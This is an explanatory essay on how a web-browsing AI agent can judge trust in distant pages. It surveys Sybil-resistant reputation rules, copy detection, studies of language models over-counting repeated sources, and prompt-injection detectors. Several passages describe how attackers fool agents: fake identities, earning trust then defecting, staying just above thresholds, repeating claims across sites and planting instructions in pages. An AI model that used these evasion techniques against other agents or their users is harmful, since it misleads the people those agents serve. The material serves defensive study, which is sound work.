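Even if every seed is safe, an attacker can study the rule that spreads trust from the seeds and arrange pages to exploit it. Christiano (2016) observes in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems are open to manipulation and are often protected only by secret algorithms or low stakes. Secrecy would protect an agent poorly, because an attacker can use the same agent and watch which pages it accepts.

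The attacker's easiest method is to create Sybil identities, which are many accounts, pages or sites that one party secretly runs. The boosting pages in a link farm are one example.

### What counts as withstanding an attack

Under the strictest standard, Sybil identities bring the attacker no gain. A weaker standard allows some gain, up to a limit that doesn't rise with the number of identities. The weakest requires only that the attack cost more than it yields, and whether it does depends on what the agent does with the page. If a link near the seed costs an attacker $200 in time and fees, the attack isn't worthwhile for one page view, but it may be for one stolen credit card.

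In *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues (2012) distinguish Sybil detection, which tries to identify fake identities, from Sybil tolerance, which limits what anyone can gain by having several identities. Tolerance suits an agent better because the agent rarely sees enough of the web to identify a whole group of fake pages.

### Rules without a fixed starting point

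Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful rule can meet the strictest standard if it treats all pages alike. Rules of this kind, such as PageRank, use only the pattern of links, so renaming the pages doesn't change their scores. Giving every page the same score is safe from Sybils, but it is useless for deciding which pages to trust.

In the proof, an attacker copies the entire web, with a fake page for every real one and the same links between them. The rule treats the copy and the original alike, so the fake version of the top page scores as much as the real one. Nobody could copy the whole web, but the lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) give a stronger version of the theorem, in which a single extra identity is enough to defeat any such rule in some network.

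A seed, the page where the agent starts, breaks the symmetry between the real web and an attacker's copy. The attacker can copy page A, but the agent still starts from the real A, which has no links to the copy.

### Dampening with the best path

Cheng and Friedman used two definitions of Sybil-proofness. A rule is value-Sybil-proof if none of the attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker's single page would have. It is rank-Sybil-proof if none of them can overtake a page that originally ranked above the attacker's.

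For rules that score a page by its paths from a trusted starting point, they gave three conditions that together guarantee value-Sybil-proofness. Dampening meets all of them if the agent takes the best path to each page:

- Making a path longer must not raise its value. Under dampening, every extra link lowers it.
- Adding another path must not lower a page's score. The maximum never falls when the agent finds another path.
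- Splitting one path into several must not raise the total. The maximum of several copies is no higher than the original.

Dampening with the best path is also rank-Sybil-proof. If a page's best path runs through the attacker's page, the page scores lower than the attacker's. The score of any page ranked above the attacker's therefore doesn't depend on the attacker's page, so the attacker can't lower it.

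Loiseau lists maximum flow, the method behind Advogato, as value-Sybil-proof but not rank-Sybil-proof. Suppose the seed can send 10 units of trust to the attacker's page and 5 to an honest page, and the attacker's page can pass 10 to the honest one. The honest page scores 15 and the attacker's scores 10. If the attacker removes its page's link to the honest page and adds one from a fake page that receives no trust, the honest page drops to 5, below the attacker's 10.

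These definitions leave a large gap because they compare one identity at a time, and under dampening a single captured link can support any number of fake identities. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds up the scores of all the attacker's identities. That total matters more for an agent than any single identity's score, since any one of the fakes can deliver a malicious installer.

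### Counting only the first arrival

In 2007, Daniel Sheldon and John Hopcroft proposed a score based on hitting time, the number of steps a random walk takes to first reach a page. A version for a single seed starts a walk at A, stops it with probability 0.15 at each step, and scores each page by the chance that the walk reaches it before stopping.

TrustRank counts every visit a random walk makes to a page, so a target that exchanged links with its boosting pages scored 3.6 times the trust it had captured. Hitting time counts only the first arrival, so nothing the target links to can raise its score. Splitting the target into several pages doesn't help either, because the walk is no more likely to reach any one of them than to reach the group, and it is as likely to reach the group as it was to reach the single page.

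The fakes' combined score is also limited to about 6.7 times the single page's score, because after arriving, a walk visits an average of 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 pages, counting the first.

| Rule | Can fake pages raise the target's score? | Total score of the attacker's pages |
|---|---|---|
| PageRank | Yes, and more pages raise it further | Grows with the number of pages |
| TrustRank | Yes, up to 3.6 times | At most 6.7 times the captured trust |
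| Dampening, best path | No | Grows with the number of pages |
| Hitting time from a seed | No | At most 6.7 times the single page's score |

Hitting time has the best record in the table, but on the path from A to E it gives E the same tiny score as splitting with dampening does, so it too is useful only for comparing pages.

### Limits set by honest mistakes

None of these rules stops an attacker from capturing more links. Several other rules have a proof that the damage depends on the links from honest parties to dishonest ones, called attack edges, and not on the number of fakes.

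Levien's bound for Advogato is the easiest to derive. Trust can reach bad accounts only through honest accounts that have certified a bad one by mistake. If three accounts that can each pass on 8 units of trust make such mistakes, at most 24 bad accounts get in, even if the attacker has created a million. Mistakes near the seed can let in more bad accounts, because accounts there have larger capacities.

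*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, by Tran, Min and colleagues, describes SumUp, a voting system that applies a similar idea. With high probability, SumUp counts no more bogus votes than there are attack edges.

SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit use random walks through a social network. Under SybilLimit, the trusted account and a suspect each send out many short walks, and the trusted account accepts the suspect only if one of its walks ends on the same link as one of the suspect's. Walks from honest accounts should often end on the same link, because the method assumes that a short walk can end almost anywhere in the honest part of the network. Walks from fake accounts mostly stay among the fakes, because few links lead out. A further check limits how many accounts can get in through the same link.

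The number of fakes SybilLimit accepts per attack edge grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. For a million accounts, the natural logarithm is about 14, so 100 attack edges would let in about 1,400 fakes, ignoring a constant factor. SybilGuard's bound is looser. SybilRank, from 2012, starts short walks from several trusted accounts and ranks every account by how much trust reaches it, adjusted for its number of links. Its bound per attack edge also grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

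These bounds are useful only if attack edges are scarce. They may be scarce in friendship networks, but anyone with an account can add one to the forum thread at B, so on the open web a limit per attack edge can amount to a limit per forum post.

### An impossibility result for referrals

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as sharing files. Members report who has worked for them, and each member uses the reports to decide whom to help next. Seuken and Parkes call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker can get work without doing any in return, or if repeating the attack makes the ratio of work received to work done grow without limit.

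They proved that such an attack always exists if the scoring rule meets four conditions:

- Adding an identity with no links doesn't change anyone's score.
- Two strangers with the same links get the same score.
- One favourable report from a trusted member can raise a stranger's score.
- A member can't gain by making false reports about work done or received.

Suppose Bob has earned Alice's trust, and Alice would help Carol if he reported that Carol had worked for him. Bob can invent Sam and make the same report about him. Alice knows nothing else about either of them, so if she would help Carol, she must also help Sam.

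Stannat and colleagues found a gap in this proof. The attack includes the work Bob had to do for Alice before she trusted him, and a single fake, Sam, brings Bob only a limited return on that work, which doesn't meet the definition of strongly beneficial. Seuken and Parkes agreed. The result holds again if we also assume that adding a second fake doesn't lower the first one's score, because Bob can then invent any number of fakes after earning Alice's trust once. Dampening satisfies that assumption, but splitting doesn't.

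Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, showed that a compromise depends on how many of the people Bob refers to Alice she must help. If she must help all of them, no rule that meets their basic conditions can prevent strongly beneficial attacks. If she need only help one, a rule can prevent these attacks by reducing her trust in Bob each time she helps someone on his word, so that he has to do more work to restore it. Bob can still gain a little from a fake identity, but not without limit.

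The argument about Carol and Sam applies to a browsing agent, although the theorem doesn't apply directly because the agent isn't trading work. If the agent will run an honest stranger's installer just because the blog at C links to it, it will also run a malicious one that the blog links to. To tell them apart, the agent needs evidence other than links, such as a checksum from the project's documentation.

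The agent could also borrow the idea of trust that runs out, by letting each page introduce only a few unfamiliar sites per task and allowing more once it has confirmed that the earlier ones were sound. The forum thread at B could then introduce three sites, say, instead of all 50. Some honest sites would be excluded because they came after the first three.

More encouragingly, Christiano's protocol lets honest users interact reliably while limiting the damage from each malicious or incompetent one. Each user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions and doesn't depend on the number of users, so losses become rare on average as users gain experience. That would suit an agent that chooses among reviewers every day, but it would do little for a user whose agent has just installed malware for the first time.

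### Defences that detect communities

In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (2010), Viswanath, Post and colleagues compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SumUp and a fourth defence, SybilInfer. The four work differently, but each in effect ranks accounts by how well they are connected to a trusted account and rejects those below a cutoff.

The researchers ran the four defences on an artificial network of two groups of 256 accounts, with only a few links between the groups. All four ranked the trusted account's own group first, but they ordered the accounts within each group differently. The same pattern appeared among 514 graduate students on Facebook and in a network of astrophysicists who had written papers together. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities did about as well as the defences built to catch fakes.

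This is a problem because honest people also form separate communities. The researchers measured how much it matters using the probability that a defence ranks a random fake account below a random honest one. A perfect defence scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

In one experiment, researchers attached 256 fakes to 512 honest accounts with 40 randomly placed links. They then gradually rearranged the links among the honest accounts, keeping the total the same, until only five joined the two halves. As the honest accounts went from one community to two, the accuracy of all four defences fell almost to that of guessing. Across eight real networks, the defences were less accurate where communities were stronger (correlation −0.81).

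In those tests the fakes' links went to random honest accounts. A further experiment kept the number of links the same but let the attacker place them among the k accounts closest to the trusted one. Accuracy fell as k shrank, and on the Facebook network it dropped to 0.5, the level of guessing, and then well below, so the defences were ranking fakes above honest accounts.

Dampening rewards the same choice. A link captured on a page five links from A gives the attacker's page a score of 0.38, while a link in the thread at B gives it 0.72. If the agent accepts pages that score above 0.5, the attacker knows to look for an open page within three links of A. A good page in another community may be many links from A and score lower than the attacker's.

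Evidence from real networks is mixed. When the Spanish social network Tuenti tried SybilRank, about 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious deserved suspension. That is a strong result against ordinary fake accounts, but their owners probably hadn't designed them to defeat SybilRank. In later simulations, attackers who could rearrange their links over time made large gains against SybilLimit and eventually evaded SybilRank too.

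Viswanath and colleagues suggest giving a defence at least one known honest or fake account in each community. For an agent, that means choosing a seed that belongs to the subject of the task.

### Four ways round a rule

Attackers can defeat a formula by violating one of the assumptions behind it. Each countermeasure below also disadvantages honest newcomers, who have short records and few links, as new attackers do.

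| Evasion | Assumption it breaks | Counter-rule | Cost to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn trust, then defect | Past conduct predicts future conduct | Let trust fade with time | Rarely used sites never build a lasting record |
| Discard a damaged identity | A bad record stays with its owner | Start newcomers low | Every new site starts with almost no trust |
| Stay just above a threshold | Attackers don't know where it is | Keep it secret or vary it at random | Similar sites get different treatment |
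| Concentrate on a few bridging links | Attack edges are scarce and scattered | Limit what any one link can contribute | Sites with a single recommendation get little credit |

**Earning trust and defecting.** *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) presents software that decides between contradictory claims when several AI agents share a memory. Without new evidence, each agent's trust score moves halfway back to a neutral 0.5 every 30 days, so a score of 0.95 drops to 0.73 after one month and 0.61 after two. Under this rule, a reliable site that an agent uses only twice a year would be back at 0.51 each time.

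Fading does little against an attacker who defects soon after earning trust, like the one in *The Long Con on the Web*, who gave five rounds of correct help first. Fading also raises bad scores, for example from 0.1 to 0.3 after a month and 0.4 after two, so an attacker who has been caught can wait for the score to recover. An agent could avoid this by letting only good records fade, but an honest site's old mistake could then count against it for years.

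Jlassi and colleagues also keep a separate score for each subject, so an agent trusted on programming starts with a neutral score on medicine. That stops an attacker from building trust on easy questions in one field and using it in another, but honest sources also have to start again in every field.

**Discarding a damaged identity.** If newcomers start with a neutral score of 0.5, anyone with a lower score can benefit by returning under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. Loiseau mentions an entry fee as one remedy. On the web, registering a domain already costs a small fee, but too little to deter an attacker who expects to steal much more.

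The alternative is to give newcomers little trust until they have a record. For high-stakes decisions, Jlassi and colleagues use the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a range for the true success rate that is wider when there are fewer observations. For a perfect record of n correct outcomes, the lower end is

n/(n + 3.84)

One correct outcome gives a site a lower bound of 0.21, five give 0.57, and it takes 35 to pass 0.9. Starting again under a new identity doesn't help, because the new identity's bound begins close to zero. But an honest site also needs 35 correct outcomes, and a small project may not get that many visits from the agent in years. An attacker with a language model can produce 35 easy correct answers in an afternoon, so the bound helps only if the earlier outcomes were about as difficult and risky as the next one.

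If the agent accepts any page that scores above 0.6, an attacker only needs to reach 0.61, which is E's score under dampening. If the agent instead picks a threshold at random between 0.5 and 0.7, it accepts E 55% of the time, but it also accepts an honest page with the same score only 55% of the time.

An attacker's chance of success depends on how often the agent picks a new threshold. If it picks a new one for every page, an attacker with five pages scoring 0.61 has a 98% chance of getting at least one through. If it picks one threshold for the whole task, all five pass or fail together, and the chance stays at 55%.

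A rule can also randomize which evidence it uses. Song and Barber describe a reputation system that calculates product ratings from a random subset of the reviews, which makes it more resistant to unfair ratings and simple attacks. This method needs many reviews to sample from, so an agent with only one path to E can't use it.

An attacker can concentrate on bridging links, because a few links into the seed's neighbourhood can support everything built behind them. Advogato's capacities limit how much trust passes through any one account. Seuken and Parkes instead recalculate a score with each possible group of up to K identities removed in turn, and keep the lowest result. With K = 1, no single recommender can raise a page's score on its own.

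This defence stops strongly beneficial attacks that use up to K fakes, provided a false report's influence is limited by how much work its author has done. But Seuken and Parkes point out that the chance of having K reports about a stranger falls exponentially as K grows. If an honest new site has a 30% chance of attracting each recommendation, it has a 9% chance of attracting two and a 3% chance of attracting three, whereas an attacker can attract them deliberately.

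### Reputation schemes for AI agents

Designers of marketplaces for AI agents have returned to these formulas. *TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) adapts PageRank to help users find a suitable agent. Each agent has a list of numbers that represents its reputation on different topics. When one agent calls on another, it passes on some of its reputation, mainly on the topic of that interaction. Interactions that involve a payment count three times as much as ordinary ones, and those with hidden content count 0.3 times as much.

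Seliuchenko tested the scheme on 50 simulated agents in eight fields and measured success by the share of the top five results that matched the field of the search. Without an attack, this share averaged 78% over ten searches.

| Attack | What the attackers did | Matching results |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil pair in another field | Two finance agents called each other and five well-connected agents | 78% |
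| Sybil pair in the same field | Two medical agents called each other and four medical targets | 74% |
| Reputation laundering | A malicious agent sent calls through a clean intermediary | 78% |
| Vote ring | Five finance agents called one another in a loop | 80% |

Seliuchenko concludes that the scheme resists all four attacks, but the measure can't establish that because it counts a result as correct whenever the agent works in the right field, even if the agent is malicious. A fake finance agent that reaches the top of a finance search counts as a success, which may be why the vote ring appeared to improve the results. The test also covers only 50 results, five from each of ten searches, so the largest effect, 4 percentage points, is a change of two results.

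The attackers' own rankings are better evidence. In one test, two malicious agents that made 148 calls to others ranked 39th and 42nd out of 50. But reputation flows from the calling agent to the agent it calls, so most of those calls gave away the attackers' reputation and left less for them to pass to each other.

An attacker who had read the formula would try to receive calls from reputable agents, especially paid calls, because the scheme gives one paid interaction as much weight as ten with hidden content. The attacker could offer a cheap, honest service until enough respected agents had paid for it, and then defect. None of the four attacks uses this strategy or adapts to its ranking. Seliuchenko acknowledges that the scheme doesn't handle interactions designed to distort its estimate of hidden content, and that it doesn't yet reduce the weight of interactions as they age.

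Jlassi and colleagues' software appears to have stronger protections. It ignores how confident an agent says it is, and it keeps both claims if their scores are almost the same. On an artificial benchmark, it replaced a correct value with a wrong one in 13% of its decisions, compared with 23% for a rule that always accepts the latest claim. The benchmarks consisted of online rumours, conflicting answers from web sources and simulated claims, but none included an attacker who had studied the scoring rule.

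To test a rule fairly, researchers would publish it, give the attacker a fixed number of captured links and new identities and a fixed amount of waiting time, and measure how often the agent does something harmful. Viswanath and colleagues came close to this in their 2010 Facebook experiment, which held the number of links constant and let the attacker choose where to put them.

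## When do several routes to the same claim restore trust?

So far the agent has only one path to E, which scores 0.61 under dampening. Suppose it now searches for the program's name and finds a second blog that recommends E's installer. How much trust this adds depends on how the agent combines the two recommendations and whether the second blogger knew anything the first didn't.

### Two routes at 0.6

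If we round E's score to 0.6 and assume that each route is independently sound with that probability, then both routes are sound with probability 0.36, exactly one with probability 0.48, and neither with probability 0.16.

If one sound route is enough to show that E is good, the agent can add 0.36 and 0.48 and trust E at 0.84. Maurer's metric combines paths this way.

The bloggers are more like witnesses, though. Each has answered whether E's installer is genuine, and each is right 60% of the time. Because they gave the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the 0.48 chance that only one is right drops out. If the agent thought yes and no equally likely beforehand, and the bloggers judged independently, the probability that they are right is now 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. If one blogger copied the other, or both copied a third page, it stays at 0.6, as with a single blogger.

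Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, criticise an earlier system, TruthFinder, for using the "one is enough" calculation on witnesses, because the calculation ignores sources that disagree and gives an overconfident result.

Agreement is stronger evidence when a wrong answer could take many forms. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right with probability 0.6. If only one wrong answer is possible, they both give it with probability 0.16. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, they give the same one with probability 0.016, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.96. But an attacker who writes both pages will put the same wrong answer on both.

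Many sources partly depend on one another. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how strongly three agreeing reports from one source support a claim if each report is right 65% of the time. The last column converts their results into probabilities, starting from a 50% chance that the claim is true.

| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
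|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.69 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 0.65 |

### Routes that share a page

A user of PGP, a system for encrypting and signing email, can find out whose key signed a message by following a chain of certificates in which each key's owner vouches for the next key. One false certificate makes the chain unreliable, so Reiter and Stubblebine (1997), in *Path Independence for Authentication in Large-Scale Systems*, searched for several independent chains, which share no intermediate key. If an attacker controls k keys and k + 1 such chains agree, at least one chain contains none of the attacker's keys.

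In the largest sample tested, only 16% of the pairs of keys joined by a short chain had a second one that shared no intermediary with the first. The sample contained about 40% of the certificates, so the percentage was probably higher in the full network.

Two routes from A often run through the same page. Suppose the thread at B is sound with probability 0.8 and links to two blogs, each of which leads to a good page with probability 0.75. Each route is still sound with probability 0.6. The chance that at least one is sound is 0.8 × (1 − 0.25²) = 0.75. It would be 0.84 if the routes were independent, but both fail if the thread is bad.

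Software can detect a shared page, but Reiter and Stubblebine acknowledge that it generally can't tell when two keys belong to people who act together. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, tests the origin of the information instead of the path. Two items count as independent only if each has an acceptable original source and they have none in common, so an item whose origin the agent can't trace can't confirm anything.

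### Shared mistakes

Site owners seldom say where they copied something from, but shared errors can reveal it. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sites will give the same true answers without copying, but are unlikely to make the same mistake unless one copied the other or both copied a third.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava turned this into a formula in 2009. In their main test, they assumed that 20% of pairs of sources are dependent, that a copier copies 80% of its values, that sources err 20% of the time, and that each question has 100 possible wrong answers. With those settings, the odds that two sources are dependent change as follows:

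- Each true answer they share multiplies the odds by 1.2.
- Each false answer they share multiplies the odds by about 400.
- Each disagreement divides the odds by 5.

Ten shared true answers raise the probability of dependence from 0.2 to 0.61, while a single shared mistake raises it to 0.99. The method then counts a likely copier's answer as less than a full vote. Identifying the copiers and identifying the false answers each depend on the other, so the method alternates between the two until the results stop changing.

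The researchers tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops, covering 1,263 computer-science books. They checked 100 of the books against their covers. A simple majority vote gave the right authors for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also weighting each shop by its accuracy raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for just 58%, so being copied was not a sign of accuracy.

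Dong and colleagues also simulated attackers trying to replace a true value in a set of 25 other sources. A thousand plain copiers failed, but six succeeded when each made up half of its other values, which made them look independent. Four succeeded when they copied 80% of the values of a source that was right about everything else.

A browsing agent would struggle to use this method, which needs many facts from each source, because the agent may have only one or two pages from each site. The method is also slow. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues) says that existing techniques could make finding the truth ten to a hundred times slower.

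### Judging a site by its facts

An agent could also consider how often a site has been right before. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) scored sites by the accuracy of their facts instead of by links. They used 2.8 billion statements that Google's software had extracted from the web, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". By default, every site starts with an assumed accuracy of 80%. The method estimates which value of each fact is most probable, given the sites that state it, then rescores each site by the average probability of its statements, and repeats. It also estimates whether the software misread a page, because misreadings were far more common than errors by the sites.

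The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The researchers inspected 100 random sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the method can find good sites that few people link to.

Most of the other 15 sites had earned their scores with trivial facts, such as a Hindi film site's statement that its films are in Hindi. Only about 119 million of more than two billion pages had at least five usable facts. A site that scrapes accurate data from others also scores well, and the researchers had no copy detector that could handle billions of pages.

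New claims are a bigger problem for an agent. If the installation steps on E appear nowhere else, the agent has nothing to compare them with. A site's good record also gives little protection against a single lie. A site with 999 true statements and one false one would score about 0.999, and the false one could be the address of a malicious installer.

### How language models weigh repetition

Agents mostly rely on a language model to weigh sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or organisation, with each table attributed to an invented source. The models generally chose information from governments over newspapers, and from newspapers over individuals and social media accounts.

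Repetition reversed that order. When two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same table, every model preferred it to the government's. Two copies from a single account shifted the models' preference by 30 points on average, nearly as much as the 34 points for two accounts. But when one copy of the table named both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. They responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. An instruction to ignore repetition reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Extra training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced it by up to 79% in one small model.

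Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested the same weakness with news reports. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table gives the share of claims the models accepted.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
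| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, counted copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but overcorrected. It also rejected true claims and gave less weight to the three copies than to a single unlabelled report. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, a problem that removing copies can't fix.

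All four models are old by late 2026. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 2,976 artificial cases where the prompt gave each report's reliability and the correlation between reports. When the reports were independent, telling these two models to count each source once increased their average squared error by 0.044. Switching from perfect weighing to the rule would add almost exactly that much error, so the models must have been weighing the reports nearly perfectly without it. For a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction reduced error when the reports were copies but increased it when they were independent.

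Strong models can therefore do the calculation if they are given the correlation, but no web page provides it. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of research agents, found that many models could trace several citations to one weak origin when asked, but didn't lower their confidence accordingly in ordinary answers.

Models have similar trouble judging signs of quality. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had six models estimate a figure from four conflicting sources, one of which backed its number with statistics. Impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for the sample, increased that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Most of the models could spot the more obvious errors when they saw the claim alone. Telling them to check the numbers made some of them distrust valid statistics too.

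Repetition may matter less for research agents because one bad document can be enough to mislead them. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), the authority and style of a misleading document affected whether agents adopted its conclusion, while additional documents had little further effect. *DRNOISE* (2026) reports that adding a misleading document lowered the accuracy of one agent running on GPT-5.4 by 48 percentage points.

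Asking other AI agents is a poor way to get a second opinion if they have read the same pages. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared one feed still accepted rumours more than half the time when they took a majority vote, or when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. Even when they read different pages, models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

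### A network of 150 sites

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated claims from a Moscow-based network called Pravda about a third of the time. The network consists of about 150 seemingly independent sites, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites repost material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) notes that about 40 of them are in Russian and have domain names referring to regions of Ukraine. An agent that counted domains could mistake these 40 for dozens of local outlets.

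*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found much less of this. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025). Alyukov and colleagues attribute those references to data voids.

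The two studies addressed different questions, and 13 prompts are too few to show how common the problem is. Neither result shows that a chatbot repeated a claim because many sites carried it. If data voids are the cause, a single Pravda page could have done the same damage wherever no better page existed, though millions of articles fill more voids than one article can.

### Checks an agent can make

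Copying is also routine among honest publishers. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. An agent should therefore expect some of its sources to overlap even when nobody is attacking it.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it costs to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Different owners | Several sites run by one company | A few cheap domains with hidden or false owner details |
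| Different wording | Reprints | Almost nothing, since a language model can reword a page |
| New names, figures or quotations | Rewrites of one article | Little, since a model can invent them |
| Different original source | Many pages that rely on one report | Little if the agent accepts a citation unopened, much more if it has to find the claim on a site the attacker can't edit |
| Publication dates | Which page came first, or a sudden burst of copies | Nothing for a date on the page, but an old copy in an independent archive requires planning ahead |

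Comparing wording catches only lightly edited copies. In Metales and colleagues' tests, a text-matching program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Checking whether an article added new names, figures or quotations worked better, catching between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, and 74% when the model added invented details. But this check caught only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had relied on the same source, because journalists usually add their own material.

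The agent can then show its model one report from each group of copies. In a test that inserted false claims into 15,084 real articles, this reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from about 60% to 9% for copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. The method can't detect separate sources that agree in advance on a lie.

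Tracing the original source is the most useful of these checks. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a workable test, which is to check where each page's support for the claim ultimately comes from. Two newspapers that print the same press release count as one source, while two reporters who each gathered facts at the same event count as two. A page that only says "several outlets report" doesn't count as an additional source.

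In E's case, the second blog adds little if its author only repeats what C says, and five more blogs like it would add no more. Dates won't show whether the installer is genuine, since a real release and an attack could both produce a burst of posts in the week that somebody registered E's domain. A listing for the same installer in an operating system's software catalogue would be better evidence, if the catalogue's maintainers had checked the program themselves. An attacker can publish another blog in minutes but would have to deceive those maintainers to get the installer listed.

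## Should a distant page be allowed to influence what the agent does?

A listing in a well-run software catalogue might raise the agent's confidence in E from 0.6 to 0.95. Whether 0.95 is enough depends on what the agent is about to do. It may be enough to mention E to the user but not to run E's installer.

### How sure the agent needs to be

Let p be the probability that a page is sound, G what the user gains if the agent acts on a sound page, and L what the user loses if the agent acts on a bad one. Acting is worthwhile on average if p · G is greater than (1 − p) · L, which means

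p > L/(G + L)

Suppose the right installer saves the user ten minutes, while a malicious one makes them spend 1,000 times as long, or about four working weeks, recovering accounts and money. The agent should run the installer only if p is above 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. In the two-state model with g = 0.95, p is already too low one link from the seed. A page three links away would meet the threshold only if each link led to a bad page no more than about once in 3,000 times.

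If the agent only wants to quote the program's release date, a wrong answer might do twice as much harm as a right one does good, so a probability of 0.67 is enough. The table shows how many links a page can be from the seed before dampening lowers its score below the required probability.

| Loss compared with gain | Probability needed | Factor 0.85 | Factor 0.95 | Factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
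| Half | 0.33 | 6 links | 21 links | 109 links |
| Equal | 0.50 | 4 | 13 | 68 |
| Twice | 0.67 | 2 | 7 | 40 |
| 10 times | 0.91 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1,000 times | 0.999 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the factor, the agent can go two links or forty from the seed for a release date. The factor makes no difference for the installer, because even 0.99 rules out every page except the seed.

The probability also depends on the action. Attackers have more reason to publish fake installers than fake release dates, so a value of g estimated from all links is probably too high for the pages where a mistake would do the most harm.

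An agent can also reduce L. If it ran the installer in an isolated virtual machine with no access to the user's files or accounts, the loss from a malicious file might be only twice the gain, and the threshold would drop to 0.67. Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* that the confidence an agent needs should depend mainly on whether the action can be reversed.

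They also point out that stopping can be expensive. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor ends the process, which protects the data but loses the deposit. If stopping costs S, the agent should continue when

p > (L − S)/(G + L)

If the loss is 10 times the gain, a stopping cost of 3 times the gain lowers the threshold from 0.91 to 0.64. An attacker could exploit this by getting the agent to commit money early, so the agent should check the pages it depends on before it takes the first irreversible step.

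### Looking for attacks in the text

Software can also check a page for injected instructions before the agent reads it. For *BrowseSafe*, Zhang and colleagues built 14,719 malicious and harmless sample pages and tested more than 20 detectors on 3,680 of them. The best was a model they had trained on the other samples. It caught 84% of the malicious pages and wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless ones, for an F-measure of 0.904. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.863 but took more than 20 seconds per page, while the trained detector took less than one.

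Those results are good, but not good enough for the installer. Suppose a page has a 0.95 chance of being sound and every bad page contains an injected instruction. If the detector finds nothing, the chance that the page is sound rises to 0.992, still below the required 0.999. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a fake download page can do damage without containing an injected instruction.

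BrowseSafe tests single pages, without following links. Errors add up when an agent reads several pages. If the detector's misses are independent, it has a 40% chance of missing at least one of three malicious pages. An agent that reads 20 harmless pages has a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. The detector's F-measure also fell to 0.788 when attackers' text appeared in parts of the page that its training samples hadn't covered.

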